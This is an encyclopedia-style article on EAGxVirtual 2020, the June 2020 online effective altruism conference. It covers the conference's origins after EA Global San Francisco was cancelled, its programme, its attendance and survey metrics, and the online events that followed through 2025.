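# EAGxVirtual 2020: the online effective altruism conference of June 2020

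## The cancelled San Francisco conference and its online replacement in March

EAGxVirtual 2020 was an online conference for people interested in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways to do the most good. German EA groups and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs the movement's main conference series, held it in mid-June 2020, with the main programme on 13 and 14 June. More than 1,400 people from 57 countries attended, according to CEA's *Mid-year update (2020)*, making it the largest EA conference up to then.

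CEA called off EA Global: San Francisco 2020 at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Its direct replacement was EA Global: Virtual 2020, an online event smaller than EAGxVirtual, on 21 and 22 March. In April, when EAGxVirtual was still two months away, CEA's executive director, Max Dalton (2020), wrote in *CEA's plans for 2020* that CEA had "pivoted" the San Francisco conference to an online format, and gave viewing and meeting figures. Some accounts mistakenly describe EAGxVirtual as the replacement, but it belonged to a different series and seems to have grown out of a conference planned for Berlin.

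### EA Global and EAGx

CEA sees its job as looking after the conferences, local groups and online discussion site (the EA Forum) where people learn about effective altruism and act on it. It leaves promoting individual causes, such as global health, to other organisations. Its conferences usually last two or three days and combine talks and workshops with many one-on-ones, private conversations that two attendees schedule with each other.

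CEA compares its EA Global and EAGx conferences to TED and TEDx. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2020), the web page for the March event, explains the difference, though its general guidance has since been revised. For an EA Global conference, CEA staff choose the content, decide who gets in and run the production. They look mainly for people from anywhere in the world who already have a solid understanding of the movement's core ideas and are taking significant action because of them, such as in their choice of career. For an EAGx conference, members of the community do the same work with CEA's money and support, including access to its event app. The audience is broader and usually regional, and attendees should know the core ideas but may still be working out what to do about them.

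The cancelled San Francisco conference and its online replacement in March were both EA Global conferences, while the June event was an EAGx. The two online conferences of 2020 therefore drew on different pools of people, and CEA was at a different stage of learning to run such events each time.

### The decision to cancel

On the weekend of 29 February and 1 March, CEA emailed everyone due to attend in San Francisco to say that it had appointed a board of advisors to help it decide whether to cancel or reschedule the conference. The advisors would consider factors including recent data on the spread of the virus in the Bay Area and in the places many attendees would be travelling from. CEA said it might still hold the conference as scheduled.

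In *Joan Gass*, the transcript of the talk that opened the March conference, Joan Gass (2020) explained that there was a board because Amy Labenz, who led the preparations, had spent months on the conference and did not trust herself to be objective about cancelling it. Labenz asked each advisor who made a recommendation what would change their mind. She also collected arguments in an anonymous document so that nobody would weigh them by their author's seniority. Gass was CEA's managing director and was praising a colleague to a friendly audience, but she had watched the discussions without being a member of the board, and her account is specific.

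Meanwhile, users of the forecasting website Metaculus were making their own estimates on the question *Will EA Global San Francisco be cancelled or rescheduled due to COVID-19?* The median forecast was near 60% on 1 March. The final community forecast was 85%, from 108 forecasters, and the question resolved as "Yes".

The case for cancelling was less obvious at the time than it looks now. One commenter on the EA Forum estimated how much cancelling would reduce each attendee's risk in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The commenter assumed that a young, healthy person who caught the virus had a 0.5% chance of dying, that 5% of the world would catch it, and that cancelling EA events would cut an attendee's chance of infection by a twentieth. Multiplying these gives 12.5 micromorts, which the commenter rounded to 10. The commenter equated one micromort with drinking half a litre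 of wine, so cancelling would reduce an attendee's risk about as much as giving up five litres of wine. By this estimate, the conference might well have been worth the risk.

The replies criticised the framing more than the arithmetic. One commenter was fairly unconcerned about his own risk but worried about passing the virus on to older or frailer people, and did not want to impose his tolerance for risk on others. A reply about personal risk gave a fatality rate of about 0.1% for young people, a fifth of the first commenter's figure. That change alone would reduce the benefit of cancelling to 2.5 micromorts, but the reply's author still disliked the odds, since catching the virus would double or triple a young person's chance of dying that year. Another argument was that every input was uncertain, so a mildly cautious person should plan for a worse case than the best guess, in which cancelling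 would save well over 10 micromorts per person. San Francisco was also a likely place for an early outbreak. These seem the better arguments, because the original estimate left out everyone an attendee might go on to infect, which is the main concern for an event to which people fly from several continents.

CEA made its decision within days of the email. The exact date is unclear, but it was no later than the evening of 5 March, California time, when local EA organisers cited the decision as one of their reasons for suspending medium and large meetings throughout the Bay Area. The area then had about 30 confirmed cases in a population of 7 million. Two neighbouring counties, San Mateo and Santa Clara, soon advised people to cancel non-essential public events, but the local organisers noted that the health department in San Francisco, where the conference was to be held, was still advising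 against cancellation.

Its wording was cautious. The conference would "not be going ahead as planned", which left room for a postponement.

### Three plans, and what became of them

By the middle of March, CEA had decided to hold a virtual conference on 21 and 22 March and the next in-person San Francisco conference in 2021. It had also decided to increase the capacity of EA Global: London, due from 30 October to 1 November, so that the worldwide community could gather in one place.

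Only the first went to plan. The London conference remained a possibility until the summer. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will EA Global London 2020 be cancelled or rescheduled due to COVID-19?* (2020), which opened in early May, put the chance of either at 80%, and the question resolved as "Yes" on 8 July. *EA updates for September 2020* (2020) lists no London conference among the autumn events, but it includes an online student summit on 24 and 25 October, one week before the London dates. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2020 annual review* (2020) counts six events for the year, all held online.

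*Save the dates 2021 EA conferences* (2021), which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published early that year, listed no San Francisco conference. CEA scheduled another online gathering, EA Global: Reconnect, for the March weekend. It also scheduled London again, first for April and then for 29 to 31 October to improve the odds of meeting in person. Metaculus' *Will EA Global London 2021 be cancelled, rescheduled, or moved online again?* resolved as "No", so the large London gathering that CEA had promised for the autumn of 2020 took place a year late.

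### A conference built in two weeks

The organisers had about two weeks to put the March conference together, and told attendees this when apologising in advance for slow replies. The conference had a public part and a private part.

The public part was a video broadcast from 10:30 am to 2:30 pm Pacific time on both days. CEA chose the hours to suit the United States and Europe, where most of its attendees lived. The broadcast ran from 5:30 to 9:30 pm in London and began at 11 pm in India. A host presented live between items from the organisers' home in Detroit, and Labenz gave a live welcome, but most of the programme was prerecorded. Most of the talks were recorded shortly before the weekend. Two came from earlier EA Global conferences, and CEA included them to test whether people would watch old material again. CEA was trying out several kinds of content for later events.

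The rest of the broadcast came from "Ask Me Anything" sessions. In the days before the conference, several speakers opened posts on the EA Forum where anyone could leave a question. Speakers in earlier sessions had typed their replies, but these speakers answered on camera. CEA played the answers during the broadcast and put them on YouTube afterwards. This was a practical way to let the audience take part in a programme that was mostly prepared in advance, although the answers came some days after the questions and people couldn't follow up.

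For the private part, CEA used Grip, the event app it had already set up for San Francisco. Attendees filled in a profile, looked through other people's and booked one-on-ones, which now took place in a "virtual meeting room" inside the app. CEA considered these meetings one of the most valuable parts of any conference, but said it was very unsure how well they would work by video. It therefore limited the rooms to people who had registered for San Francisco, to find any faults before opening the rooms to more people. Everyone else could use a Forum thread to post contact details and say whom they hoped to meet.

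The event showed some signs of haste. One viewer who had not registered for San Francisco could not save sessions in the online agenda, and worried that they would be unable to open the broadcast links too. Another asked for breaks between the talks. CEA replied that it had fitted as much as it could into four hours because of the time zones, and suggested pausing the video and catching up at one and a half times the speed. Over the weekend it extended the meeting slots in Grip by a week, to 29 March.

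### What CEA measured

CEA used three measures from its surveys of conference attendees to assess the online events of 2020. *Likelihood to recommend* is respondents' average answer, on a scale from 0 to 10, when asked whether they would recommend the event to a friend with similar interests. The *net promoter score* (NPS) is the percentage of respondents who answer 9 or 10 to the same question minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Events with the same average can have different NPSs. If everybody answers 8, the average is 8 and the NPS is 0, but if half answer 9 and half answer 7, the average is still 8 and the NPS is 50. A *new connection* is a person the attendee met at the event and would feel comfortable contacting afterwards, for example to ask a favour.

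In March, 456 people were active on Grip and 270 joined the conference's space on Slack, a group messaging service. The YouTube broadcast, which anyone could watch, peaked at 325 simultaneous viewers. Dalton's April figures add more than 3,000 live views of talks (not unique viewers) and 438 one-on-one meetings. Each meeting involved two people, so active Grip users averaged slightly under two meetings each.

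Attendees' average likelihood to recommend the March event was 7.82, somewhat below the 8.2 to 8.5 that in-person EA Global conferences normally score. Attendees of colour gave lower scores than white attendees, while women and non-binary attendees gave scores very similar to men's.

The shortfall in new connections was much larger. Attendees reported an average of 4.4, compared with 9.6 at EA Global: London 2019, and only 37% made five or more, compared with 80% in London. CEA chose the London comparison for its mid-year update, but it is a demanding one. The average at the 2019 San Francisco conference, the natural predecessor of the cancelled event, was 7.2. The online conference's average was roughly two fifths lower than San Francisco's and more than half lower than London's.

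Even the 4.4 may be too high. It is more than twice the number of Grip meetings per active user, probably both because people also met in other ways, such as on Slack, and because those who answered the survey had met more people than those who didn't.

CEA said it met about half of its goals for the weekend. It found the three case studies of strong impact it wanted from the conference, and 89% of survey respondents agreed that EA Global was a place where they felt welcome, which was above the 80% target and in line with earlier conferences. It missed its goal that the average attendee should feel comfortable contacting at least five new people, and it did not match the recommendation scores of London 2019. The missed target for connections matters more than a count of goals suggests, because CEA put so much weight on personal meetings.

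There is thin evidence of effects that the survey averages would not show. CEA later learned that seven new founders and staff of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, had come to it through EA Global events. But that total combines the March conference with the 2019 ones, and CEA did not separate them.

CEA attributed the weaknesses partly to the format. One lesson in its annual review was that an online conference needs more interactive elements than the March one had. CEA was still pleased with the number of meetings, given that the event cost much less than a conference in a hired venue, and attendees reported that they came away more motivated. In April, Dalton committed CEA to running at least two more online events before the end of the year, and the June conference was the first large test of what CEA had learned.

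## How the June conference was organised and what it offered

### From Berlin to every time zone

The June conference started out as a European one. Around the end of April 2020, it still appeared in a monthly list of EA events as "EAGx Berlin 2020 (virtual)", described as Europe's annual EAGx conference. By mid-May it was called EAGxVirtual 2020, and the organisers were promising a programme that spanned all time zones. The dates, 12 to 14 June, did not change.

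A member of NEAD, the umbrella association for EA in Germany, confirmed in early 2021 that a team had planned an EAGx conference in Berlin and that the cancelled event had turned into EAGxVirtual. The team still existed and was interested in trying again that year if the pandemic allowed. This account is second-hand, since NEAD was not one of the organisers. But NEAD worked closely with the German groups, and the unchanged dates fit the account, so the Berlin origin seems fairly secure.

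CEA ran the conference jointly with three local groups, EA Berlin, EA Leipzig and EA Hamburg, and with effektiv-spenden.org, a German website founded in 2019 that passes donations on to charities working on global health, climate change and animal welfare. The organisers announced the event as the joint work of EAGx organisers from many countries, and CEA described it similarly afterwards. But all of CEA's named partners were German, and it is unclear how much of the planning people in other countries did.

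Sebastian Schwiecker answered questions on behalf of the team behind the Unconference, a follow-up event on 20 June, but it is mostly unclear how CEA and the German groups divided the work.

### Admission and price

Anyone with minimal involvement in effective altruism could apply, and having read a few articles or a book was enough. The organisers advised complete newcomers to look at some introductory material first, and expected to admit most other applicants. Applications stayed open until the conference began on the Friday, which would have been difficult with a venue of fixed size.

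Local groups helped to recruit attendees. EA Aachen (2020), a group in western Germany that was not among the organisers, shared the announcement in its May newsletter and encouraged all readers to register. Anyone who was unsure whether the conference was for them, or who wanted to talk about effective altruism privately first, could book a chat with a member of the group's board.

Attendees chose what to pay, with a minimum of $5 and a suggested price of $40. The organisers estimated that they would cover their costs if everybody paid $40. They also offered a "benefactor" ticket at a suggested $80, which paid for the buyer and supported one other attendee. One benefactor ticket at that price and one $5 ticket would together bring in $85, slightly more than two tickets at $40, so each benefactor could make up for one attendee who paid the minimum.

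One applicant counted about 40 questions on the application form, many asking for detailed information, and worried that they would put people off. He could see why a physical conference with limited places might want a long form, since it favours people who are willing to make an effort, but he couldn't see the use of one online.

An organiser replied that most of the questions were optional and had nothing to do with admission. CEA wanted the answers to learn what kinds of people its events attracted and which content and meetings they found most valuable. Half of the attendees got an especially long application form and a shorter registration form later, while the other half got a short application and a long registration. After similar feedback, the organisers had also tried to separate the few real application questions more clearly from the rest.

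This satisfied the applicant, who had applied on 12 May, before the clarification. His worry was still reasonable, because people who give up halfway through a form don't usually write in to explain why, and half of the applicants faced the long form before they knew whether they had a place. But more than 1,000 people had already applied by the time of the reply, and the organisers were hoping for the biggest EA event yet.

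In *CEA mid year update 2020* (2020), CEA wrote that it had moved admissions to new software, begun answering applications in batches and hired extra help to handle the large volume. It said these changes seemed to be saving time. The software, Zoho, linked the application forms to ticketing and bulk email, so staff could see all applicants in one place. They could also use it to pick out people for particular parts of an event.

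### Volunteers

When applications opened, the organisers set a deadline of 18 May, almost four weeks before the conference, for people who wanted to help moderate content or be considered for the mentorship programmes. CEA also had a "Guides" programme for first-time attendees. As an example of how it could use the new software, CEA said staff could list newcomers who might benefit from the programme, but it did not link this example to the June conference in particular. The number of volunteers and their exact duties are unclear.

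The Forum user mjamer came into the EA community in 2020 through Marisa, the "volunteer ambassador" assigned to her at EAGxVirtual, which may or may not have been another name for a Guide. Marisa made her feel comfortable sharing her doubts and insecurities, then suggested that she volunteer for Rethink Charity, where Marisa worked. mjamer went on to work there and at other EA organisations. Her account comes from a tribute written after Marisa's death, so it can't be taken as typical, but it shows that at least some newcomers had a particular person to turn to. This matters more at an online event, where people can't start a conversation with whoever is standing nearby.

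### One-on-ones

The organisers made one-on-one meetings the main focus of the conference. Attendees arranged and held them in Grip, as in March. The conference also had group discussions and speed meetings, which were a quicker way to meet several people. Attendees used Slack for written group discussions.

One attendee, who had met about 60 people at his previous EA conference, posted a guide on the Forum to making good use of the meetings at this one. He advised others to list in their profiles two or three questions they wanted to settle, such as whether to look for work on pandemics, and something they could help others with. He recommended that a first message to a stranger say what was interesting about that person's profile and offer a time to talk. He also suggested booking some meetings for the weeks after the conference, because people's calendars filled up quickly.

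He thought Grip's scheduling was poor and preferred Calendly, a separate service in which people publish their free times and others pick one. He held his calls on ordinary video services. He estimated that arranging a meeting by message could take ten minutes, or four hours for two dozen meetings. If many attendees did as he suggested, Grip's count of meetings will be too low.

Some people found video calls difficult. mjamer, who had only recently got over some of her nerves about video calls with new people, asked whether he would consider offering audio-only calls. He sometimes found video a hassle himself, and added the suggestion to his guide. She thought that being able to choose how and when to appear on camera might even be an advantage of online conferences for people who find face-to-face networking daunting.

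### Talks and questions

The programme mixed live and prerecorded sessions, including talks and live Q&As. The talks and Q&As were on YouTube, and EARadio, a podcast of effective altruism talks, later released many of them as audio.

Several sessions dealt with the pandemic or issues it raised. Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farm animal welfare at the foundation Open Philanthropy, spoke about animals after COVID-19. The biologist Kevin Esvelt discussed how to use society's response to the pandemic to make deliberate misuse of biology less likely. His example was the security of DNA synthesis.

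In a talk on global development, Hauke Hillebrandt argued against "randomista development", an approach that many people in the movement rely on. This branch of development economics evaluates and promotes measures that researchers can test in randomised controlled trials. The talk drew on work with John Halstead, and its title contrasted economic growth with that approach. Ruth Levine and Caitlin Tulloch discussed the strengths and limits of using data and evidence to decide where money should go.

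The talks on animals covered much more than farming. Marianne van der Werf asked how advocates in Europe and North America could support advocacy in other parts of the world. Simon Eckerström-Liedholm described a difficulty in helping wild animals, which is that people want their efforts to have lasting effects but also want to be able to undo any that turn out to be harmful, and more lasting changes may be harder to reverse.

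Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship gave a talk on decision-making tools for people who make many high-stakes choices, such as charity founders. Marcus Davis of the research organisation Rethink Priorities held a Q&A. Julia Wise spoke about why the effective altruism movement was not more diverse and what to do about it. Asya Bergal examined the reasons people give for thinking that human-level AI will not come soon, and Baobao Zhang explained how research on public attitudes could inform AI governance.

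CEA also used the conference to promote its Forum. Aaron Gertler gave a talk on why attendees should post there, and ran a brainstorming session as part of it. The promotion led to the Forum's biggest ever spike in new users, according to *CEA mid year update 2020*.

### Lightning talks

The organisers chose 12 five-minute videos from attendees' submissions and showed them in one session. Some speakers represented organisations, and others presented research they had done in their spare time.

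Jennifer-Justine Kirsch of Fish Welfare Initiative made the case for helping farmed fish. About 111 billion are alive on farms at any time, more than twice the number of chickens, and she knew of only two EA-aligned organisations that focused mainly on them. She said the work was difficult because people farm about 370 species, each with its own needs, and because the pandemic had made the group's farm visits almost impossible. Sid Efromovich introduced Generation Pledge, whose members promise to give away at least 10% of any inheritance within five years of receiving it. About 40 people had signed, and he estimated their pledges at $750 million. Other speakers covered antibiotic resistance, Chinese consumers' interest in cultivated meat, and feeling unqualified to give a talk.

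Michael Aird gave the most philosophical of these talks. He started with a donor who has $1 billion and wants to protect the long-term future. To choose between, say, preventing nuclear war and preventing engineered pandemics, the donor needs some idea of how likely each is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Such estimates are poor because there are no past cases to learn from, many published figures are quick guesses, and most come from people who worry about these risks more than others do.

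Aird considered the alternatives. A donor with no beliefs about the likelihoods can't set priorities at all. A donor who ignores the experts has to rely on personal guesses, which have most of the same faults as the experts' estimates. Describing likelihoods in words hides disagreements, since a "remote possibility" might mean one in a billion or one in a hundred. He concluded that people should make numerical estimates and compare as many as they can. He had built a public database of such estimates that anyone could add to, partly because he feared that the community was relying too heavily on an informal 2008 survey of about 15 people.

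The database makes it easier to see how much the estimates differ. Aird himself noted that many of the estimators have worked together or read each other's work, and the database does less to address this problem. Ten similar estimates from such a group are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and a longer list can make agreement look stronger than it is.

### The Unconference

From the start, the organisers had encouraged attendees to arrange their own sessions in the week after the conference. They formalised this with the EAGxVirtual Unconference on Saturday 20 June, an event whose sessions the participants propose and choose. It was meant especially for people who had never presented their ideas to a broad audience or who wanted feedback on something new. The organisers provided the timetable, technical support and publicity, and left everything else to the participants.

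Anyone who wanted to run a session posted a proposal as a comment on the EA Forum and said whether an early or a late slot would suit them. Other users voted on the proposals until the morning of Monday 15 June. The plan was to take the eight with the most votes for each of two blocks, 10 am to noon and 7 to 9 pm German time, making 16 sessions in all. Two sessions ran in parallel, each with 15 minutes for a talk and 15 for questions.

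The early block fell in the middle of the night in California and the early afternoon in India. The late block began at 10 am in California, which was 10:30 pm in India. Most people could attend one block, but few could comfortably attend both.

The organisers received nearly 30 proposals, a few of them too late for the vote. On 19 June they published a schedule based on the votes and the speakers' availability. The Unconference was open to everyone, including people who had not attended the main conference. Attendees could also find the sessions in Grip.

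The vote favoured proposals posted early, because they had more time to collect votes. It presumably also favoured well-known Forum users, although the event was intended for people without an audience. But the comments gave even unsuccessful proposals some of the feedback that the Unconference was supposed to provide. When a member of the Qualia Research Institute proposed a talk on the idea that the intensity of pleasure and pain follows a long-tailed distribution, a reader asked whether the institute had published in peer-reviewed journals and was told that two papers were in preparation. Rachel Atcheson, who worked on animal welfare in New York City's government, offered a session on politics, heard from someone who had researched the same subject in Britain, and invited him to present with her.

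One such exchange followed a proposal by Douglas Pike, who argued that the movement was underrating work against slavery. He estimated that The Freedom Fund, a charity, had spared people in India from bonded labour (forced work to pay off a debt) for about $80 each. When a reader asked for the calculation, Pike replied that the charity had spent $18.9 million in three Indian states. He subtracted $8.9 million for spending outside the period over which evaluators measured the results, then divided the remaining $10 million by 125,000, the fall in the number of bonded labourers.

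Pike's sum is right, but he credits the charity with the whole fall in bonded labour. If it was declining anyway, or other organisations or the government contributed, the true cost per person was higher. The figure of 125,000 also came from the charity, because the outside evaluators had counted households with at least one bonded labourer, not individual labourers. But Pike was open about his method, which made these problems easy to find.

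Danny Lipsitz, a teacher, gave one of the selected talks. Explaining effective altruism had often left him defending utilitarianism to someone who didn't want to be convinced, so he looked for wording that kept the main ideas and dropped the philosophical argument. One viewer especially liked his plainer terms, such as "personal advantage" instead of the movement's term "comparative advantage". Lipsitz acknowledged that although his students could follow the reasons for preferring one charity to another, surveys after the lessons suggested that this did not always change how they thought.

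By 6 July most speakers had agreed to have their talks on YouTube, and participants had written shared notes on all the sessions. Aird, who had also presented, suggested holding an Unconference every month or two and keeping proposals open for votes from one event to the next. Schwiecker thought every month might be too often but every three or six months could work. He had no plans to organise another himself, and invited Aird to start planning one.

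## Attendance, feedback and the lessons drawn

### Attendance and meetings

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) exceeded all three of its published numerical goals for the June conference, which were 1,000 attendees, at least 700 one-on-ones and a net promoter score (NPS) above 30. In its mid-year update of August 2020, CEA reported 1,424 attendees from 57 countries, 2,495 meetings in Grip and an NPS of 43. It said it had achieved "almost all" of its goals for the event, but did not name any it had missed.

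The target for meetings was low, since 1,000 people would have held about 960 meetings at the March rate. CEA may have expected fewer from an audience with more newcomers. Grip had 1,389 active users in June, so if every meeting had two people, each user averaged about 3.6 meetings, nearly twice the March figure. CEA did not say how many users had no meetings.

According to the update, attendees spent over 3,000 hours watching talks, or about two hours each. In its annual review, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) raised the estimate to about 5,000 hours, or three and a half hours each. It called its viewing estimates conservative but wasn't confident in them because it had used different platforms for different events. Even three and a half hours is a small part of a two-day programme. The review also reports 1,389 attendees (the number of active Grip users) and "over 60" countries.

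The YouTube audience peaked at 434 simultaneous viewers, only a third more than in March, although the number of active Grip users had tripled. The June programme covered all time zones, which probably spread the viewers out. Slack had 1,025 members, equal to 72% of attendees.

Grip also recorded 10,456 connections, each linking two people's profiles in the app. There were more than four connections for every meeting, so most linked pairs can't have met through Grip. CEA's survey defined new connections differently, as new people whom respondents felt able to contact, and the average was 4.9. Counting each Grip connection for both people gives about 15 per active user, three times as many.

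The average number of new connections rose only slightly from 4.4 in March, even though meetings per user nearly doubled. Some of the extra meetings may have been between people who already knew each other. The people who answered the two surveys may also have differed in how active they were.

### What attendees reported

Half of the survey respondents said they had made a minor change to their plans, and over a third had changed their mind about something. In its annual review, CEA wrote that half had changed their plans, omitting the word "minor". It did not say what the changes were or how many people carried them out.

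Attendees of colour gave the June conference higher recommendation scores than white attendees did, whereas the opposite was true in March. Women and non-binary attendees also scored it higher than men did. CEA wrote that for many attendees with no local group, this was their first chance to go to an EA event and meet people in the movement from other places.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) quoted two attendees in its review. One had met the president of Stanford's EA group and expected the group at the University of California, Berkeley, to work with Stanford's by sharing speakers or running an online course. The other was new to the movement and had doubted whether they fitted in. Seeing the variety of people and ideas made them "much more confident and comfortable" about calling themselves part of the community. CEA chose both quotations, so they are examples of how the conference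 could help someone but little evidence of how often it did.

The record rise in new Forum users after the conference also led to some new posts. CEA estimated that Aaron Gertler's talks in June and at the student summit in October persuaded at least a dozen people to write their first posts. Angela Aristizabal discovered the Forum through the June talk and wrote a post about geographic diversity in effective altruism. Through the comments she met people from Brazil and began working with them on a project for Generation Pledge, the organisation that Sid Efromovich had presented in the lightning talks. Her story is better evidence than a survey answer given just after the event, because it includes what she did afterwards.

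### Cheaper and easier to reach, but fewer connections

CEA concluded that online conferences were worth running. They were normally "not quite as good" as in-person ones, but they cost less and more people could attend. CEA tentatively planned to keep holding them alongside in-person events after the pandemic. Its surveys suggested that the online events of 2020 were very good at keeping attendees motivated, more so than EA Global: San Francisco 2019. Their main weakness was that attendees made few new connections. Attendees consistently told CEA that meetings and new connections were the most valuable part of its conferences.

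CEA did not publish the cost of the June conference, but its annual figures allow a rough estimate. Its events programme cost $560,000 in 2020 and drew 4,252 attendees to six online events, or about $132 per attendee. *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, CEA's web page for its more recent conferences, gives a cost of $500 to $2,000 per person, with EAGx conferences towards the lower end.

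The cost gap is smaller per connection. Attendees of the six online events reported an average of 4.6 new connections, at about $29 per connection. Attendees of a good in-person conference report about ten, which would cost $50 to $200 each at the more recent prices. This comparison favours the online events in some ways, because two of the six were short introductions and prices have risen since 2020. If the true online average was half of what people reported, each connection cost about $57, and a cheap in-person EAGx might have done as well.

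The online average is probably too high. At least 350 people answered the June survey, about a quarter of attendees. If they averaged 4.9 new connections and everyone else made half as many, the true average was about 3. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q4 2020* (2021) describes the same problem at the online student summit that October, where survey respondents reported 4.3 new connections on average but the app recorded only 1.07 meetings per student. CEA thought the gap arose mainly because respondents had taken part more than other attendees, although some people had also booked meetings outside the app.

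CEA also noticed that viewing fell considerably over the course of its online events. It considered making future ones shorter, with fewer talks or more interactive sessions.

### Comparing different audiences

The table below shows the averages from several CEA surveys. Some of the recommendation scores come from SEADS (Swiss EA Data Science), a group that analysed the surveys for CEA.

| Event | Format | New connections | Likelihood to recommend |
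|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global: San Francisco 2019 | In person | 7.2 | 8.21 |
| EA Global: London 2019 | In person | 9.6 | 8.51 |
| March conference 2020 | Online | 4.4 | 7.82 |
| June conference 2020 | Online | 4.9 | 8.44 |
| EA Student Summit 2020 | Online | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| EA Global: London 2021 | In person | 10.24 | 9.1 |
| EA Global: London 2021 | Online | 2.41 | 8.1 |

CEA described the June score of 8.44 as in line with in-person events. This is true of EA Global, but the June conference was an EAGx, and the three 2019 EAGx conferences that SEADS analysed all scored slightly higher, from 8.53 to 8.63. The difference is small enough to be chance, given how much the 350 or so answers varied. The improvement on March is harder to explain by chance, and may reflect better organisation, a different audience or both.

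When CEA published its mid-year update, a commenter on the Forum asked how the June conference compared with London 2019 for similar people, or for people who had already been to two EA Global conferences. CEA replied with charts of recommendation scores, valuable experiences, new connections and motivation, separated into first-time and returning attendees. The June conference had changed more minds than London, particularly among first-time attendees. Fewer people had made important connections, although CEA also said that a similar number had made at least one. These statements are hard to reconcile without the underlying numbers.

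The commenter noticed that first-time attendees made fewer connections than returning ones. He suggested that newcomers might book fewer meetings, attract less interest from others or spend more time on the talks. This weakens the comparison with London, because an event with many newcomers would produce fewer connections per person even if it were held in person.

Separating the two groups only partly answers his question. Returning attendees at an open EAGx may still differ from those CEA selected for London, and CEA did not track the same people across both events. The surveys were also voluntary and relied on attendees' own judgment of whom they could contact and whether their plans had changed.

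The March conference is more comparable to San Francisco 2019, because only people who had registered for San Francisco could use its meeting rooms. Attendees still made far fewer new connections. The rushed preparation may explain some of the difference, but a change in audience probably explains little of it. The online format therefore seems to have reduced connections even among CEA's usual attendees.

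### What makes people recommend a conference

CEA wanted to know which parts of a conference best predicted whether people would recommend it. SEADS had surveys going back to 2016 but left out those from 2016 and 2017 because their structure was too different. It sorted the remaining questions into three groups: community (such as feeling welcome or meeting new people), content (such as the quality of talks) and logistics (such as the food).

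It then built a statistical model out of many decision trees, each of which predicts a person's score from their other answers. The model rates a question's importance by comparing two measurements of each tree's accuracy. In models of this kind, the second is usually taken after randomly shuffling the answers to that question. If the predictions get much worse, the original answers were helping to predict the score.

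Community questions were the best predictors for London in 2018 and 2019 and for the 2019 EAGx conferences. In March 2020 content mattered more, perhaps because the talks were unusually good or the opportunities to meet people were poor. In June, after the organisers had added an icebreaker session and more moderators on Slack, community questions were again the best predictors. SEADS concluded that organisers should put any extra effort into helping people meet and feel welcome, especially at in-person events.

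The evidence for this advice is fairly weak. In the three analyses for which SEADS gave figures, the models explained only 13% to 21% of the variation in recommendation scores. Answers to questions about content and logistics did better at predicting overall satisfaction. To CEA's surprise, satisfaction was not closely related to whether people would recommend the event. The two online surveys did not include a question about satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the same was true of them.

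A commenter objected that the results showed only correlation, and that SEADS should have said so earlier in its post. Causation could run the other way, since someone who enjoys a conference for other reasons may remember it as more welcoming. SEADS had acknowledged that the links might be spurious, but its advice to organisers depends on the links being causal. An organiser could test this by offering an icebreaker to a random half of attendees and comparing their scores with those of the other half.

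SEADS also found no significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity in how many new people attendees at the March conference felt able to contact or how many meaningful one-on-ones they had. The same commenter asked whether any differences were small or there was too little data to detect them. Only 122 respondents had given their gender, so the second explanation is quite possible. CEA had expected larger differences, and said the result had informed its work on diversity.

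### In person and online at the same conference

EA Global: London 2021 had about 900 people in the venue and 630 online. In-person attendees made 10.24 new connections on average, and online attendees made 2.41. The NPS was 73 in person and 29 online.

Here at least the event and the date were the same, but people had not been randomly assigned to the two formats. CEA also admitted that it had not optimised the online side. One of its staff later explained that organisers had concentrated on the venue, and that speakers and attendees there were often too busy to meet people online. Online attendees made half as many connections as attendees had in June 2020, which suggests that an online conference works better as a separate event. CEA came to prefer separate events for this reason.

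Response bias also remained a problem. About 74% of in-person attendees answered the survey, compared with 39% of online attendees. CEA expected this to inflate the online figure more than the in-person one, so the true gap was probably larger.

One regular attendee doubted that CEA should count connections, since many might lead nowhere. He suggested asking a random sample of attendees some months later whether they had followed up. CEA's events team broadly agreed and said it already planned to do this.

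### Later online conferences

EAGxVirtual took place again in October 2022, with almost 900 attendees. By then the organisers had replaced Grip with Swapcard, another event app, and added Gathertown, a virtual space where people can walk up to each other and start talking. In *Progress Open Thread* (2022), the organisers invited attendees to share what they had gained. One speaker described an unplanned conversation in Gathertown with people from Moscow, Australia, India and Tanzania and a student in Costa Rica. A first-time attendee who had known one or two people in the movement came away with 10 to 15 whom they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. The organisers had asked for good news, so attendees who gained little from the conference had little reason to reply.

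The 2023 conference was free, unlike the one in 2020, and the organisers accepted the vast majority of applicants. In *Curious about EAGxVirtual?*, Rodriguez, Berezhnoi and Dion (2023) answered questions from people considering attending. Several local groups planned for their members to take part from a shared room. Berezhnoi thought this was especially useful where home internet was unreliable, because a group could book a university room with a good connection.

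*EAGxVirtual 2024*, the web page for the November 2024 conference, stated that admission would not depend on previous involvement in effective altruism. The organisers also streamed talks to the public. More than 1,000 people from over 75 countries took part, more than in 2022 but fewer than in June 2020.

In 2025 CEA replaced EAGxVirtual with EA Connect, held online from 5 to 7 December. Solar and Sargent (2025) wrote in *Save The Date* that the format would be very similar, but that CEA would organise the event itself and wanted to establish it as a separate series. Registration was free and open to everyone.

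The largest change was to one-on-ones. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Connect 2025* (2025), only people whom CEA had previously accepted to an EA Global or EAGx conference could request meetings with other attendees. Newcomers could message anyone but could request meetings only with mentors. CEA had about 120 mentors and expected more than 1,500 newcomers, so giving each newcomer one 15-minute call would have taken more than three hours per mentor. CEA warned that some newcomers might not get a meeting.

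The reason given for the restriction on the EA Connect website was that newcomers gain more from structured mentorship than from unguided networking. The site included no figures, but the claim fits the 2020 finding that first-time attendees made fewer connections.

More than 3,000 people had registered for EAGxVirtual 2020 two weeks before it began. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) counted 2,630 attendees at CEA's online events in 2025, up from 1,230 in 2024. They called EA Connect the largest event CEA had ever run. They classed people at online events as "exploring" effective altruism, one stage earlier than people at in-person EAGx conferences. CEA now uses its main online conference mostly to introduce people to the movement.

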